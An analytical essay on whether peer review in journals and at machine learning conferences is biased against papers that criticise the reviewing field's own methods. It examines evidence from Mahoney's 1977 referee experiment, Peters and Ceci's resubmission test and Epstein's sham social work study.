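# How peer review treats research critical of a scientific community's own practices

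## How criticism of a field reaches print, and what would show bias against it

Peer review is the assessment of a scientific paper by other researchers in the same field, usually before a journal or conference publishes it. According to Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, the Royal Society asked independent referees for reports as early as 1832, but formal review was largely absent from science until the 1970s. Nobody refereed Crick and Watson's 1953 paper on the double helix. Reviewers today are mostly unpaid, and editors choose them because they know the subject.

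A critical paper is one whose findings, if readers accept them, count against the methods, results or conduct of the community that reviews it. It might report that a study's result did not hold when the study was repeated with new data or the original data (a failed replication), or prove that a popular statistical method gives wrong answers. The criticised party is whoever the paper faults, such as earlier researchers, a journal, a whole field or a company. The people best qualified to judge a critical paper are often the criticised party, or their former students and collaborators.

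The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), described four norms that he took to govern scientific life. One of them, organised scepticism, requires scientists to suspend judgement and test beliefs by logic and evidence, including beliefs that other institutions treat as beyond question. Merton was thinking mainly of conflicts with churches, governments and economic interests. For honesty inside science he relied on another norm, disinterestedness, which he thought held up because fellow experts check each other's results, a "rigorous policing" with few parallels elsewhere. When a paper criticises the field's own practices, the experts who check it have a stake in the outcome.

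The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, gave four conditions a community must meet for its criticism to be effective. First, it must have publicly recognised venues for criticism. Lee and Schunn, applying her scheme, note that journals and conferences are the obvious ones. Second, there must be uptake, which means that the community changes its beliefs over time in response to criticism and does not merely tolerate it. Third, critics and those they criticise must share public standards of evaluation. This condition obliges the community to attend to relevant criticism, but also entitles it to ignore criticism that has no bearing on its goals. Fourth, intellectual authority must be equal enough that agreement comes from argument and not from political or economic power, though Longino does not require everyone's opinion to count equally on every matter.

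### A paper's way through a journal

A paper by company employees may first need company clearance, an employer's review of the paper before its staff may submit or release it. Once a paper is submitted to a journal, an editor can reject it without sending it to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. According to Aczel and colleagues, most journals desk-reject a large portion of their submissions as off topic or not competitive. Most decision letters stay private, so outsiders seldom learn the reasons. The editor may work in the criticised field or may have accepted the article that the new paper criticises, so the criticised party can already influence the decision at this stage.

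Papers that the editor does not reject outright go to reviewers, often two, who write reports and recommend a decision. An editor looking for expertise will naturally think of the researchers whose work the manuscript discusses. Aczel and colleagues list the obstruction of papers unfavourable to a reviewer's own research among the known abuses of peer review. How much damage one hostile report does depends on the editor. Some editors mostly relay the reviewers' overall judgment, while others weigh the arguments themselves, and the same journal can have both kinds.

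Critics of a published article have a second route, the post-publication critique, which is a letter, comment or paper that faults the article and usually goes to the journal that printed it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, gives the criticised authors a formal role in its 2021 flowchart, *Handling post-publication critiques*. The editor first decides whether the journal will consider the critique and whether evidence supports it. The original article's handling editor or reviewers may assess the critique unless they have a conflict of interest. If the assessment is favourable, the original authors see the critique and get a deadline for replying. If they don't reply, the journal publishes the critique anyway.

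Journals differ a good deal in how early they let the criticised authors in, and with what power:

- Under BMC Agriculture's *Matters Arising* policy, the critique goes to the original authors for a formal response first, and independent referees may see both afterwards.
- Ecology's *Comments and Replies* policy lets the original authors send in a signed review, which the editor treats as an addition to the regular reviews and not as a substitute.
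- The *Critical Finance Review*, or CFR, asks the original authors for a memo that is never anonymous and does not decide the outcome.
- The editors behind American Political Science Review's *Notes from the Editors* (2024) show a submitted critique to its targets only once they have conditionally accepted it.

In an extreme case that a journal's editor brought to COPE, the journal's policy at the time allowed criticised authors to referee a comment on their own work. The journal rejected the comment after review.

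Excluding the original authors from review also has a drawback, since they know the experiment best. *Must replication attempts be battlegrounds?* grants that they may write hostile reviews to block a failed replication but doubts that banning them from review would help. The editors of the neuropsychology journal *Cortex*, Chambers, McIntosh and Della Sala (2021), often invite original authors to review replications but don't automatically give their opinion more weight than that of other experts. Signing reviews is important because it lets the critic, as well as the editor, know who wrote a report and allow for the writer's interest in the outcome.

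### A paper's way through a machine learning conference

In machine learning, conferences review and publish most of the research that would go to journals in other fields. One of the largest is NeurIPS, whose main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Reviewing that many papers requires a fixed schedule.

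The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers describes the review process. Reviewers bid on the submissions they would like to read, and the bids help determine who reviews each paper. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Each paper also has an area chair, a more senior researcher who recruits reviewers, leads their discussion and makes an initial decision. A senior area chair and the program chairs then go over that decision. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) states that the judgement of area chairs "largely determines our program".

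A criticised researcher can enter this process as a bidder, a reviewer or an area chair. The conflict-of-interest rules keep people away from papers by family, close friends, recent colleagues, recent co-authors, and their own doctoral advisers or students. These rules seem aimed chiefly at favouritism, and none explicitly covers a reviewer whose own work the submission attacks. A catch-all clause lets people declare any other personal conflict that would seriously compromise fairness, and only the program chairs can see the declaration. A critic could in principle use this clause to keep a particular person away, but the chairs may have a doubtful declaration investigated, and authors who make a false one to steer the assignment can lose their review. Double-blind review does not help much either, because it hides the critic's name but the reviewer still recognises their own method in the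 paper.

Conference deadlines also give critics little time to answer reviewers. Under the NeurIPS (2026) timetable, authors saw their reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July to respond. Discussion with the authors ran to 3 August, and the reviewers and area chair then conferred privately for another week. Authors may report new results in their response but may not submit a revised paper. So if a reviewer with a stake in the criticised method asks for one more experiment, the critic has days to run it, where a journal might allow months. But rejection is quick, and the next conference will probably assign different reviewers. The conference has no equivalent of the journal's invited reply, so the criticised party cannot respond publicly under its own name as part of the procedure, and any influence it has comes through anonymous reviews.

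Authors at NeurIPS 2026 also chose one of five contribution types for their paper. One type is "Negative Results", for which the NeurIPS handbook says the bar "is expected to be high". None is for criticism of earlier work. The handbook does tell area chairs to counter the biases they notice in reviews, and it acknowledges that unfashionable subjects often do not get fair treatment.

### Null results and criticism

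Two biases come up often in this literature. Publication bias is the tendency for a study's chance of publication to depend on what it found rather than how well it was done. Confirmatory bias in reviewers is the tendency to judge the same method more harshly when its result contradicts their beliefs. The term goes back to the psychologist Michael Mahoney, who tested journal referees for it in 1977. Publication bias is a pattern in what gets published, and reviewers' confirmatory bias is one of its many possible causes.

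Most research on publication bias concerns null results, studies that looked for an effect and did not find one. This research does not prove that science suppresses criticism, because a null result need not criticize anyone. A trial in which a new drug fails to beat a placebo threatens nobody if nobody had staked a reputation on the drug. Criticism can also be a positive result. A study showing that a field's standard software inflates its findings has a clear effect and a large sample, and it threatens many people. People probably confuse the two categories because a failed replication belongs to both. Confirmatory bias can even favour null results, since a reviewer who is sure that telepathy does not exist will welcome an experiment that failed to find it.

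Unpublished null results and unpublished criticism also have different causes. *Bias in Peer Review of Forensic Psychiatry Publications* (Felthous, Wettstein and Nassif, 2025) reports evidence that peer review favours positive findings, but also that some studies did not find this bias, and that a larger factor may be researchers who never submit their null results. That explanation applies poorly to a critic who has spent a year reanalysing someone else's data and badly wants it published. Fear of making enemies could also keep critics from submitting, but that is a separate hypothesis and needs separate evidence.

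### Why a rejection proves so little

A critical paper may be rejected because it is weak. Critics make mistakes, misread the work they criticize, or find errors that don't affect its conclusions. Selective venues also reject most of the papers they receive. NeurIPS rejected three in four submissions in 2025.

Chance also plays a large part in which papers are published. Aczel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript correlated at only 0.34 on average, so one reviewer's score accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other's. Prominent journals have rejected work that later led to Nobel Prizes. A good critical paper can therefore be rejected even if no one is biased against its criticism.

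Bias against critical papers means that a critical paper is less likely to be accepted than an uncritical paper of the same quality. Outsiders can usually see, at best, the overall acceptance rate of each group, which depends on the quality of the submissions as well as on how the venue treats them. Suppose a venue accepts 40% of strong papers and 10% of weak ones, whether or not they are critical. If half of the uncritical papers are strong, it accepts 25% of them. If only a fifth of the critical papers are strong, it accepts 16% of those, which is nine percentage points lower even though the venue is unbiased. Bias can also exist when the two rates are equal. If four-fifths of the critical papers were strong, an unbiased venue would accept 34% of them, so an acceptance rate of 25%, the same as for uncritical papers, would be a sign of bias.

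Showing bias therefore depends on judging the quality of the criticism, and the usual judges are the reviewers whose fairness is in doubt. There is no independent measure of quality to settle the question. Aczel and colleagues observe that researchers have not even agreed on what a good review is.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The types of evidence differ mainly in how well they deal with this problem. The most common type, the author's own account, deals with it least well. *She sent a letter pointing out problems with a published article* (2021), a blog post, relays one such story from an economist who wished to remain anonymous. A doctoral student, Claudia Troccoli, found what the economist called a major statistical mistake in a paper in a top economics journal and sent in a comment. Six months later the editor rejected it despite two very positive referee reports, having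 just learned of an unwritten policy against accepting comments. If the story is accurate, the comment was not rejected for being weak, since the journal's own referees backed it. A journal with such a rule also fails Longino's first condition, whatever its editors feel about critics. But the story is second-hand and the editor's side is missing. An account backed by letters and reports can establish that something happened once and how it happened, but not how often it happens, because authors with a grievance are more likely to write blog posts than authors whose critiques went through smoothly.

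Surveys reach more people and can show how widespread a belief or an experience is, but they still rely on self-reports. An author who reports a biased rejection is giving an opinion about the quality of their own paper, and few reviewers will admit to blocking a rival's paper.

Comparisons of published papers rely on records rather than memory. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, checked 330 leading journals and found that 63% accepted post-publication critiques, which is solid evidence about whether critics have a venue. They also found that in 41 of 44 replies the criticised authors maintained that their conclusions were unchanged, but this is equally consistent with stubborn authors and with weak critiques. Studies of the published record also cannot count critiques that were never published.

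An audit of submissions fills that gap by starting from everything a venue received, but it needs the rejected manuscripts, which journals keep confidential. At NeurIPS the reviews of accepted papers become public, while a rejected paper appears only if its authors opt in, so the public rejections are a self-selected group. Editors sometimes release counts. The American Political Science Review team handled 30 critiques and notices of error, 15 of them formal manuscripts, but did not report how many of the 15 were published. Even a complete audit can't account for differences in quality unless independent judges grade the papers without knowing the outcomes. Comparing a journal before and after it changes a policy helps somewhat, though other things may change in the same period.

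Only a randomised experiment can rule out differences in quality between papers as the reason for harsher reviews. The experimenter writes versions of one manuscript that describe the method in identical words but report different results, then assigns them to reviewers at random. If reviewers score the method lower when the result goes against their views, the result caused the lower score. One defence of the reviewers is that a very surprising result is some evidence that a study went wrong, so a careful reader may reasonably look harder for a flaw. That justifies extra doubt about the conclusion, but it is a much less convincing defence when reviewers call the same procedure sound in one version and defective in the other.

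Such experiments give strong evidence of cause, but only for a narrow range of cases. Aczel and colleagues note that consent is hard to obtain, that people may behave differently when they know they are in a trial, and that participating journals may differ from others. They cite a systematic review that found 24 randomised trials of peer review practices, all of which tested interventions meant to improve the process rather than how reviewers treat criticism. Only three of the 24 dealt with editors, who make the final decision and can overrule a hostile report or reject a paper before any reviewer sees it.

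## Behaviourist referees and evidence against their own method

In the 1970s, behaviourist psychologists and their critics argued about the effects of rewards. Behaviourists used rewards to reinforce behaviour, for instance by giving a child a prize for good classroom work, and the method had become popular with teachers. The critics thought that a child who gets prizes for a task may come to value the task less, and drop it once the prizes stop. If they were right, the behaviourists' main tool could damage children's interest in learning. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, described the behaviourists' response as energetic and almost uniform denial, and used the dispute to test how they would referee evidence against their own method.

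### One manuscript in five versions

Mahoney took 75 guest reviewers from the 1974 list of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods, and randomly assigned them to five groups of 15. Each referee received a short manuscript without authors' names, supposedly meant for an edited volume on behaviour modification, and was asked to judge it by the journal's criteria.

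The manuscript described an invented experiment on preschool children who could play with wooden puzzles or look at books. After a two-week baseline, one group spent four weeks earning toys for solving more puzzles. A second group had the same puzzles and books but no rewards, and a third had neither puzzles nor books. Six weeks later, all the children could choose either activity for another four weeks, with no rewards. Only this last phase was relevant to the dispute, because the critics' claim was about what happens after rewards end.

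All the referees read the same introduction and method, which an associate editor of the journal had approved beforehand. Mahoney turned a result that favoured reward into one that counted against it by swapping the labels and data of two curves on a graph, one for the rewarded children and one for the children who had simply had access to the activities. The negative version therefore showed as clear a difference as the positive one, but in the opposite direction.

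A third group of referees got only the introduction and method and were told that the rest was still in preparation. The last two groups got ambiguous data, in which one curve was higher than the other but falling. In the discussion section, one of these groups read the conclusion that reward had done no harm, and the other read that reward had undermined the children's interest.

Mahoney got 67 reviews back. The deception seems to have worked, because only four of the 57 referees who answered a questionnaire afterwards had been somewhat suspicious.

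### How the referees rated it

Referees chose one of four answers on each scale, which Mahoney scored as 0, 2, 4 or 6. For the overall recommendation, the answers were reject (0), accept with major revisions (2), accept with minor revisions (4) and accept (6).

| Version | Reviews | Recommendation | Methodology | Mentioned the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour reward | 12 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 25% |
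| Results count against reward | 14 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 71.4% |
| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 35.7% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion defends reward | 13 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 53.8% |
| Ambiguous results, discussion criticises reward | 14 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 28.6% |

On average, referees of the positive version recommended something between major and minor revisions, while referees of the negative version recommended something slightly less favourable than major revisions. The methodology ratings differed more, by nearly a full step, and this gap is more telling because the method was word for word the same in both versions. Referees rated the relevance of the topic almost equally (5.2 for the positive version and 4.9 for the negative), so the negative version's lower ratings were not simply due to a lack of interest in the subject.

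Their comments differed as well. One referee of the positive version wrote "I find little to criticize", while one referee of the negative version found "so many problems with this paper, it is difficult to decide where to begin". Among referees of these two versions, the methodology rating and the final recommendation correlated at 0.94. Mahoney could not tell whether the referees rejected the paper because they thought the method poor or called the method poor because they wanted to reject the paper.

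The versions with ambiguous results got the worst recommendations of all, and the side their discussion section took made no significant difference. If anything, referees were harder on the version whose discussion took the behaviourist side (0.5 against 1.4). So these referees were reacting to the data, not just rewarding authors who agreed with them, and they rated ambiguous results even lower than contrary ones.

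### Eight children in groups of three

The best-known result of the experiment came from a typing error that Mahoney had overlooked. According to the method section, the experimenter had randomly divided eight children into triads, which is impossible because eight is not a multiple of three. Referees who saw results had a second clue to the error, because the table listed 12 children.

Every version contained the same error, and whether a referee mentioned it is a matter of record. Three of the 12 referees who read the positive version (25%) pointed it out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the negative one (71.4%).

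Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided. It assumes that the results had no influence, so the same 13 of these 26 referees would have mentioned the error whichever version they got. There are 10,400,600 ways to pick 13 people out of 26. In 220 × 1,001 = 220,220 of them, exactly three of the 13 are among the 12 referees who read the positive version. Adding the cases with two, one or none brings the count to 245,350, or 2.36% of the total. A split at least as lopsided in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided probability is about 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

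That is weak support for such a famous number. If 4 of the 12 referees of the positive version had mentioned the error, instead of 3, the probability would have been about 0.11. A chi-squared test on all five groups gives about 0.08. The other groups don't clearly fit the pattern either. Most referees who read ambiguous data with a conclusion against reward wanted to reject the paper, but only 28.6% of that group mentioned the error, hardly more than among those who read results favourable to behaviourism.

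Some referees may also have seen the error without mentioning it. A referee who likes a paper might assume, correctly in this case, that "eight" is a typing slip and leave it to the copy editor, while a referee arguing for rejection will list it. The bias would then lie in what referees report, not in what they see. This makes little difference to the author, since the editor reads only the report.

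### What the experiment leaves open

Assessments of the study vary widely. Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, ranked it among the best controlled studies of peer review, citing its random assignment and 89% response rate, and concluded that it showed strong reviewer bias. Boudreau, in a January 2026 survey of experiments on peer review in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, treats it as an important precursor that does not provide a precise estimate.

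Boudreau's main worry is that the groups were too small. With about a dozen referees in each, a few unusually strict ones in one group could produce the gap, and Mahoney published no comparison of the groups' members. The referees did vary widely in their judgments. Among those who read the same version, agreement on the quality of the method was 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, though the referees had predicted 0.69.

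The statistical evidence on methodology is also weaker than the headline result suggests. An overall test of whether the five groups differed in their methodology ratings was not significant (F = 1.35 with 4 and 58 degrees of freedom), although the direct comparison of the positive and negative versions was (p < 0.05). Mahoney had planned that comparison in advance, so it did not require a significant overall test. But he analysed each rating scale separately, and running several tests at the 5% level raises the chance that at least one will be significant by luck. The evidence on the final recommendation is somewhat firmer, since both the overall test and the direct comparison were significant.

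Mahoney also had no referees from the opposing camp, a problem that more behaviourists would not have solved. He thought behaviourists marked down a result because it contradicted behaviourism, but perhaps referees of any school prefer a study in which the treatment worked. Both explanations predict the same ratings from behaviourists. Psychologists who thought rewards harmful could have settled this. If they had preferred the negative version, belief would be the cause. If they too had preferred the positive one, the cause would be a general preference for positive results.

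Mahoney inferred his referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for rather than measuring them, and Boudreau thinks those beliefs were probably mixed. One referee who was shown no results remarked that only a decline among the rewarded children would be worth publishing.

The group that saw no results is an imperfect neutral baseline, because its referees had less to find fault with and knew that the editor would evaluate the missing parts separately. Its average recommendation, 3.4, was close to that for the positive version and well above that for the negative one, which suggests that referees penalised the negative version but did not favour the positive one. Its methodology ratings, though, fell about halfway between those for the two versions.

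### Two camps judging telepathy

According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), J. J. Koehler's 1993 paper reported a survey of two opposed groups in the dispute over telepathy, 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, whom he found through their organisations. Each person received a description of a ganzfeld experiment, in which a "sender" tries to convey something by telepathy to a "receiver" in another place. The study was either well or badly designed, for example in its randomisation and its separation of the two people, and its result was either positive or negative. About 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied.

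Both camps gave better ratings to studies that agreed with them. A general preference for positive findings can't explain this, because the sceptics preferred negative ones. Koehler therefore ruled out an explanation that Mahoney's design had left open, although his respondents answered a questionnaire about a hypothetical study rather than reviewing a real paper.

His result also suggests that strong belief is enough to produce the effect, even with no career at stake. A failed ganzfeld experiment counts against the parapsychologists' own research, while a successful one contradicts what sceptics believe but not any work they have done. If people were mainly protecting their own practice, the parapsychologists should have been more biased. Instead, the sceptics were slightly more biased, though the difference was marginal (p < 0.10).

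### Later experiments with null results

The larger experiments since then have mostly compared a positive result with a null one. Emerson, Leopold and colleagues (2010) wrote up an invented trial of antibiotics in joint replacement and spine surgery. All the patients had a dose before the operation, and half kept receiving antibiotics for another 24 hours. One version of the manuscript reported that one regimen did better, and the other reported no difference. The researchers planted the same five errors in both versions and sent the manuscripts to 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, who knew they might receive a test manuscript that year.

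Of the 210 reviewers who returned reviews, 97.3% of those with the positive version recommended publication, against 80.0% of those with the null version. They scored the identical methods section 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the null version. On average, they found 0.41 of the five errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the null version. The difference in recommendations came mainly from one journal. Science News' *Journal bias* gives the recommendation rates as 98% and 71% at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, and 97% and 90% at *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, where the difference was not significant.

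This is much better evidence of uneven error detection than Mahoney's accident, but it has little to do with criticism. Surgeons disagreed about the two regimens at the time, and a finding of no difference doesn't imply that either side has been harming patients. Some reviewers may even have seen the positive version as more critical, since it implied that surgeons who used the regimen that did worse should change. Reviewers searched the null version harder even though it didn't threaten their field, so part of what Mahoney saw could also have happened without such a threat.

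Elson, Huff and Utz found a smaller effect. They organised a psychology conference in 2015 and added an invented abstract to the real submissions. They varied whether its main result was statistically significant and whether the study was original or a replication. They aimed partly to show that such experiments are feasible within a working review process, as they reported in *Metascience on Peer Review* (2020). According to Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, the 127 reviewers rated the abstract about one point higher on a ten-point scale when the result was significant (p = 0.039), and whether the study was original made no difference. The experimenters doubted that a difference of this size much affected which submissions their conference accepted.

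The experiment might exaggerate the preference, because an abstract of at most 300 words gives a reviewer little to judge besides the result. But the preference could be stronger in other fields, since this part of psychology was unusually alert to publication bias. The replication half of the experiment is also weak evidence about hostility to critics, because the invented abstract did not attack anything the reviewers had done.

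In another experiment, *Scientists' perception of pilot study quality was influenced by statistical significance*, 271 behavioural scientists gave 1,355 ratings of abstracts. They judged studies with significant effects to be more rigorous and more meaningful. This experiment, too, tests responses to null results rather than to criticism.

Real submissions show a weaker pattern. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed controlled trials submitted to the medical journal *JAMA*. After adjustment for the trials' quality and other characteristics, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results as for negative ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. This interval is compatible with both no bias and nearly double the odds. Reviewers' preferences may matter less once editors weigh the reports, but data from one journal are not enough to establish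 this.

Mahoney's is the only one of these experiments in which working referees received evidence, presented as a genuine submission, that their own field's method does harm. The others make it more plausible that results affect ratings of an identical method, but they do not measure how much stronger the effect is when the results count against the raters' own field.

### When a referee may demand more

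The defence that a surprising result is itself a sign of a possible flaw fits Boudreau's point that reviewers can only judge new claims by existing knowledge.

Suppose a referee receives 1,000 manuscripts on questions that the referee's field gets right nine times in ten. In 200 of them, a hidden flaw makes the result as likely to be wrong as right, so 100 agree with the field and 100 contradict it. The other 800 are sound and always reach the right answer, so 720 agree with the field and 80 contradict it. In total, 820 manuscripts agree with the field, of which 100 (12%) are flawed, and 180 contradict it, of which 100 (56%) are flawed. Before checking anything else, the referee therefore has good reason to be less trusting of manuscripts that contradict the field.

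But the same numbers also support publishing the contrary papers. The field is wrong in 90 of those 180 cases, made up of all 80 sound studies and 10 of the flawed ones. A single contrary paper should therefore lower the referee's confidence in the field's answer from 90% to 50%, even though the paper itself is suspect, while a paper that agrees with the field raises it only to about 99%. Mahoney also held that results against a theory are more informative than results for it, but he argued from the logic of falsification, not from probabilities.

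The defence also depends on good prior evidence, and for homeopathy that evidence is strong. In 2000 Resch, Ernst and Garrow published an experiment in which reviewers received one of two reports of an invented trial of an appetite suppressant. The reports differed only in the remedy, which was hydroxycitrate, an orthodox drug, in one and homeopathic sulphur in the other. Watts reported in *Times Higher Education* that reviewers rated the homeopathic paper significantly lower for importance, but that none of eight separate ratings, including one for methodology, differed significantly. Garrow was surprised that the gap was so small and thought a sound trial of an unconventional treatment had a good chance of acceptance. Marusic writes in *Science behind reviewing* that only one of the two studies of bias against unconventional treatments found any.

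In *Biased Reviewers?*, Green objected that Ernst had not asked whether there was any rational reason to use the unconventional treatment for obesity. The reviewers' marks mostly fit this argument from prior evidence, because they doubted the paper without calling its adequate method inadequate. The importance rating is harder to defend. Its lowest grade was "trivial even if true", but if homeopathic sulphur did curb appetite, the finding would not be trivial. The experiment does not test how reviewers treat criticism of their own practice, because neither report faulted orthodox medicine.

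Behaviourists in the 1970s had a weaker claim to settled knowledge, because other psychologists were publishing evidence against them on the point at issue. The two camps in Koehler's survey were equally ready to mark down the other side, but they held opposite beliefs about telepathy, so they cannot both have had good evidence.

Even when a referee has good reason to doubt a paper's conclusion, a low score for an adequate method misleads the editor, who will assume that the referee found a flaw in the method. If the editor also doubts the conclusion, the same prior belief counts against the paper twice. A referee who thinks a hidden flaw is likely can say so and ask for the raw data or a replication.

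Uneven detection of errors is harder still to excuse. It probably happens because people accept arguments that fit their beliefs at face value and scrutinise those that don't, an explanation that Edwards and Smith (1996) describe and several psychologists had already proposed. Referees with limited time can reasonably search hardest where a flaw is most likely, but eight children do not divide into triads whatever the results are, and a referee who lets that pass in a welcome paper has not checked it. If referees do this regularly, flawed studies that favour the field get into print more easily than equally flawed studies that count against it. Later referees who consult the literature for prior evidence will then find more support for the field's methods than the research gave.

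## Two covert tests of journals and how the journals responded

Mahoney's referees reviewed evidence against a method their field used. A few years later, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci, and then the social policy consultant William Epstein, tested journals by sending them manuscripts under false pretences. Their findings counted against editors and reviewers in general, so the findings could be published only if an editor accepted criticism of editors.

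### Twelve articles under invented names

For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci chose 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, one from each of 12 widely read journals. These journals rejected about 80% of submissions and let referees see the authors' names. Peters and Ceci kept the substance of each article but substituted invented authors and institutions, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent it back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Scientific journals*, a press report on the preliminary results, they also changed the titles and reworded the abstracts and first two paragraphs to make the originals harder to find in the journals' files.

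Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers (8%) recognised a resubmission. That took three articles out of the test, and the other nine went through review. The journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 referees recommended against publication, often because of "serious methodological flaws" in work that the same journal had already printed. (A magazine summary by Ceci and Peters (1982), in *Peer Review*, gives the number of articles as thirteen, but the journal paper has 12.)

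Few academics seem to have expected this. J. Scott Armstrong, who studied scientific journals at the Wharton School, described the experiment to 22 professors as if it were only a proposal and asked them to predict the results. Fourteen of them were editors or associate editors of leading journals. Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary published with the experiment, compared their average predictions with what happened:

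| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Papers recognised as already published | 66% | 25% |
| Reviewed papers rejected | 42% | 89% |
| Rejected papers faulted for adding "nothing new" | 46% | 0% |

The professors were only those whom Armstrong and his assistants could reach over five days, but they were wrong by a wide margin. The last row also weakens an innocent explanation of the rejections, that the findings were no longer new after two years, because no journal gave that as its reason.

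### Chance or the names

The journals rejected 80% of what they received. If each of the nine papers independently had an 80% chance of rejection, the probability that all nine would be rejected is 0.8⁹, or 0.134, and the probability that exactly eight would be is 9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2, or 0.302. Even without any bias against unknown authors, then, the journals would reject at least eight of the nine, as they did here, about 44% of the time. Armstrong made the same comparison and found that the acceptance rate of 11% did not differ significantly from the usual 20%.

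But the same journals had already accepted these nine papers, so if review were reliable, they should have done much better than the average submission. If a journal had an 80% chance of accepting a paper it had accepted before, the probability of eight or more rejections in nine would be about 1 in 50,000. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that review was less consistent than that, unless the new names made a large difference.

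Review that is only moderately consistent is harder to rule out. In the meta-analysis that Aczel and colleagues cite, the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings is 0.34. At that correlation, if ratings follow a normal distribution, an editor who averages two ratings and accepts the top fifth of papers would accept a little over two-fifths of previously accepted papers when two new referees review them. The editor would then reject at least eight of nine such papers about 4% of the time. So either these journals were even less consistent than that, or something, perhaps the names, counted against the papers, but nine papers are too few to determine which.

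Armstrong thought the names were the best explanation. He pointed out that the referees of the eight rejected papers were unanimous, and that both favourable reports were on the one accepted paper. If every paper had two referees and the two favourable reports were distributed at random, the chance of both being on the same paper would be 1 in 17. The referees were therefore probably reacting to something in the manuscripts, but it could have been the quality of the work rather than the names.

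He also looked at the name on the accepted paper, Wade Johnston of the University of North Dakota. The university is real (Peters worked there), and eight of nine Wharton colleagues picked it as the most prestigious of the six institutions on the test manuscripts. But a journal rejected another undetected paper with the same affiliation, so this gives the theory little support.

Peters and Ceci's test would have been stronger with a comparison group, such as a second set of papers with invented authors at famous universities, though this would have needed more journals or articles. Armstrong suggested repeating the test at journals that hid authors' names from referees. If published papers were rejected just as often there, bias against unknown names could not be the cause of the rejections.

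Even if authors' names clearly affected the decisions, that would not show whether the original acceptance or the later rejection was the mistake. Peters and Ceci suggested that the original, well-known authors might have received "a less critical, more forgiving evaluation". If so, some of the papers may have had serious flaws, and the second set of referees may have been right to reject them.

Other evidence from the 1980s suggests, though not conclusively, that authors' names had some effect on what journals published. Serebnick (1991), in *Identifying Unethical Practices in Journal Publishing*, reports that the literary journal *PMLA* published more articles by women, junior scholars and people at less prestigious institutions after it began to hide authors' names. Part of the increase may have come from those groups submitting more once they expected a fairer reading.

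A more open test at the *Journal of Pediatrics* found much less inconsistency. Its editor, Joseph Garfunkel, had 25 accepted manuscripts reviewed twice more (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The editors said they would have rejected up to 20% of them, compared with 89% in psychology. But the editors had a reason to stand by their own journal's decisions, and paediatricians may agree with each other more than psychologists do.

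### A sham study of social work

Epstein's test was closer to Mahoney's. He invented a study of a social worker's intervention with an asthmatic child and submitted it to 146 journals in social work and related disciplines. The intervention helped in half of the copies and did not help in the other half. Epstein wanted to know whether journals would favour the version that confirmed the value of social work. Unlike Mahoney, who collected only referees' opinions, he could observe the journals' decisions.

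The journals' acceptance rates are usually given as 53% for the positive version and 14% for the negative one. These figures appear in NCCPR's *The naked emperors of social work* (2009), a blog post by an advocacy group that opposes taking children from their families and accuses social work scholars of bias in favor of it.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many journals the percentages cover. If they covered all 146, split evenly into two groups, there would be about 39 acceptances in one group and 10 in the other, and chance would produce a gap that large far less than once in a thousand tries. But 8 acceptances out of 15 and 2 out of 14 also come to 53% and 14%, and for those numbers Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance. Epstein's 1990 paper describes its quantitative results as tentative, which would be an odd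 description of 39 acceptances against 10, so the percentages probably rest on far fewer than 146 decisions.

Epstein was more confident about the referees' comments. He judged that few referees at social work journals were knowledgeable or objective, and that the best reviews came from journals outside social work or with roots in other disciplines. But he was grading people who had just decided whether to accept his manuscript, and he had a hypothesis about them. The finding would have been more credible if independent graders had rated the reviews without knowing which journal each came from.

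Epstein's experiment also mixes criticism with null results. Mahoney's negative version reported that rewards did harm, whereas Epstein's reported only that an intervention had failed to help. A social work editor might reject Epstein's negative version out of loyalty to the profession, or because articles about failed treatments seem uninteresting. A comparison with journals outside social work could separate these explanations. If those journals preferred the positive version just as strongly, professional loyalty would be an unlikely cause.

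### How journals received the papers

Peters and Ceci had trouble publishing their paper. Peters told Armstrong that *Science* took a long time to reject it and advised them to try *American Psychologist*, which was also slow to reject it. Meanwhile, the editor of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that specialises in debate over controversial papers, had encouraged them to submit it there. He accepted it after major revisions.

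The journal then printed it with a large set of responses from other researchers. The publisher's online listing, *Open Peer Commentary* (2010), includes one titled "Reviewer 'bias': Do Peters and Ceci protest too much?" and another on the ethics of deceiving journals. Readers could not check the evidence, because Peters and Ceci had promised some journals confidentiality in exchange for information. Armstrong complained that nobody outside the project could find out which papers Peters and Ceci had used, who the referees were or what the reports contained.

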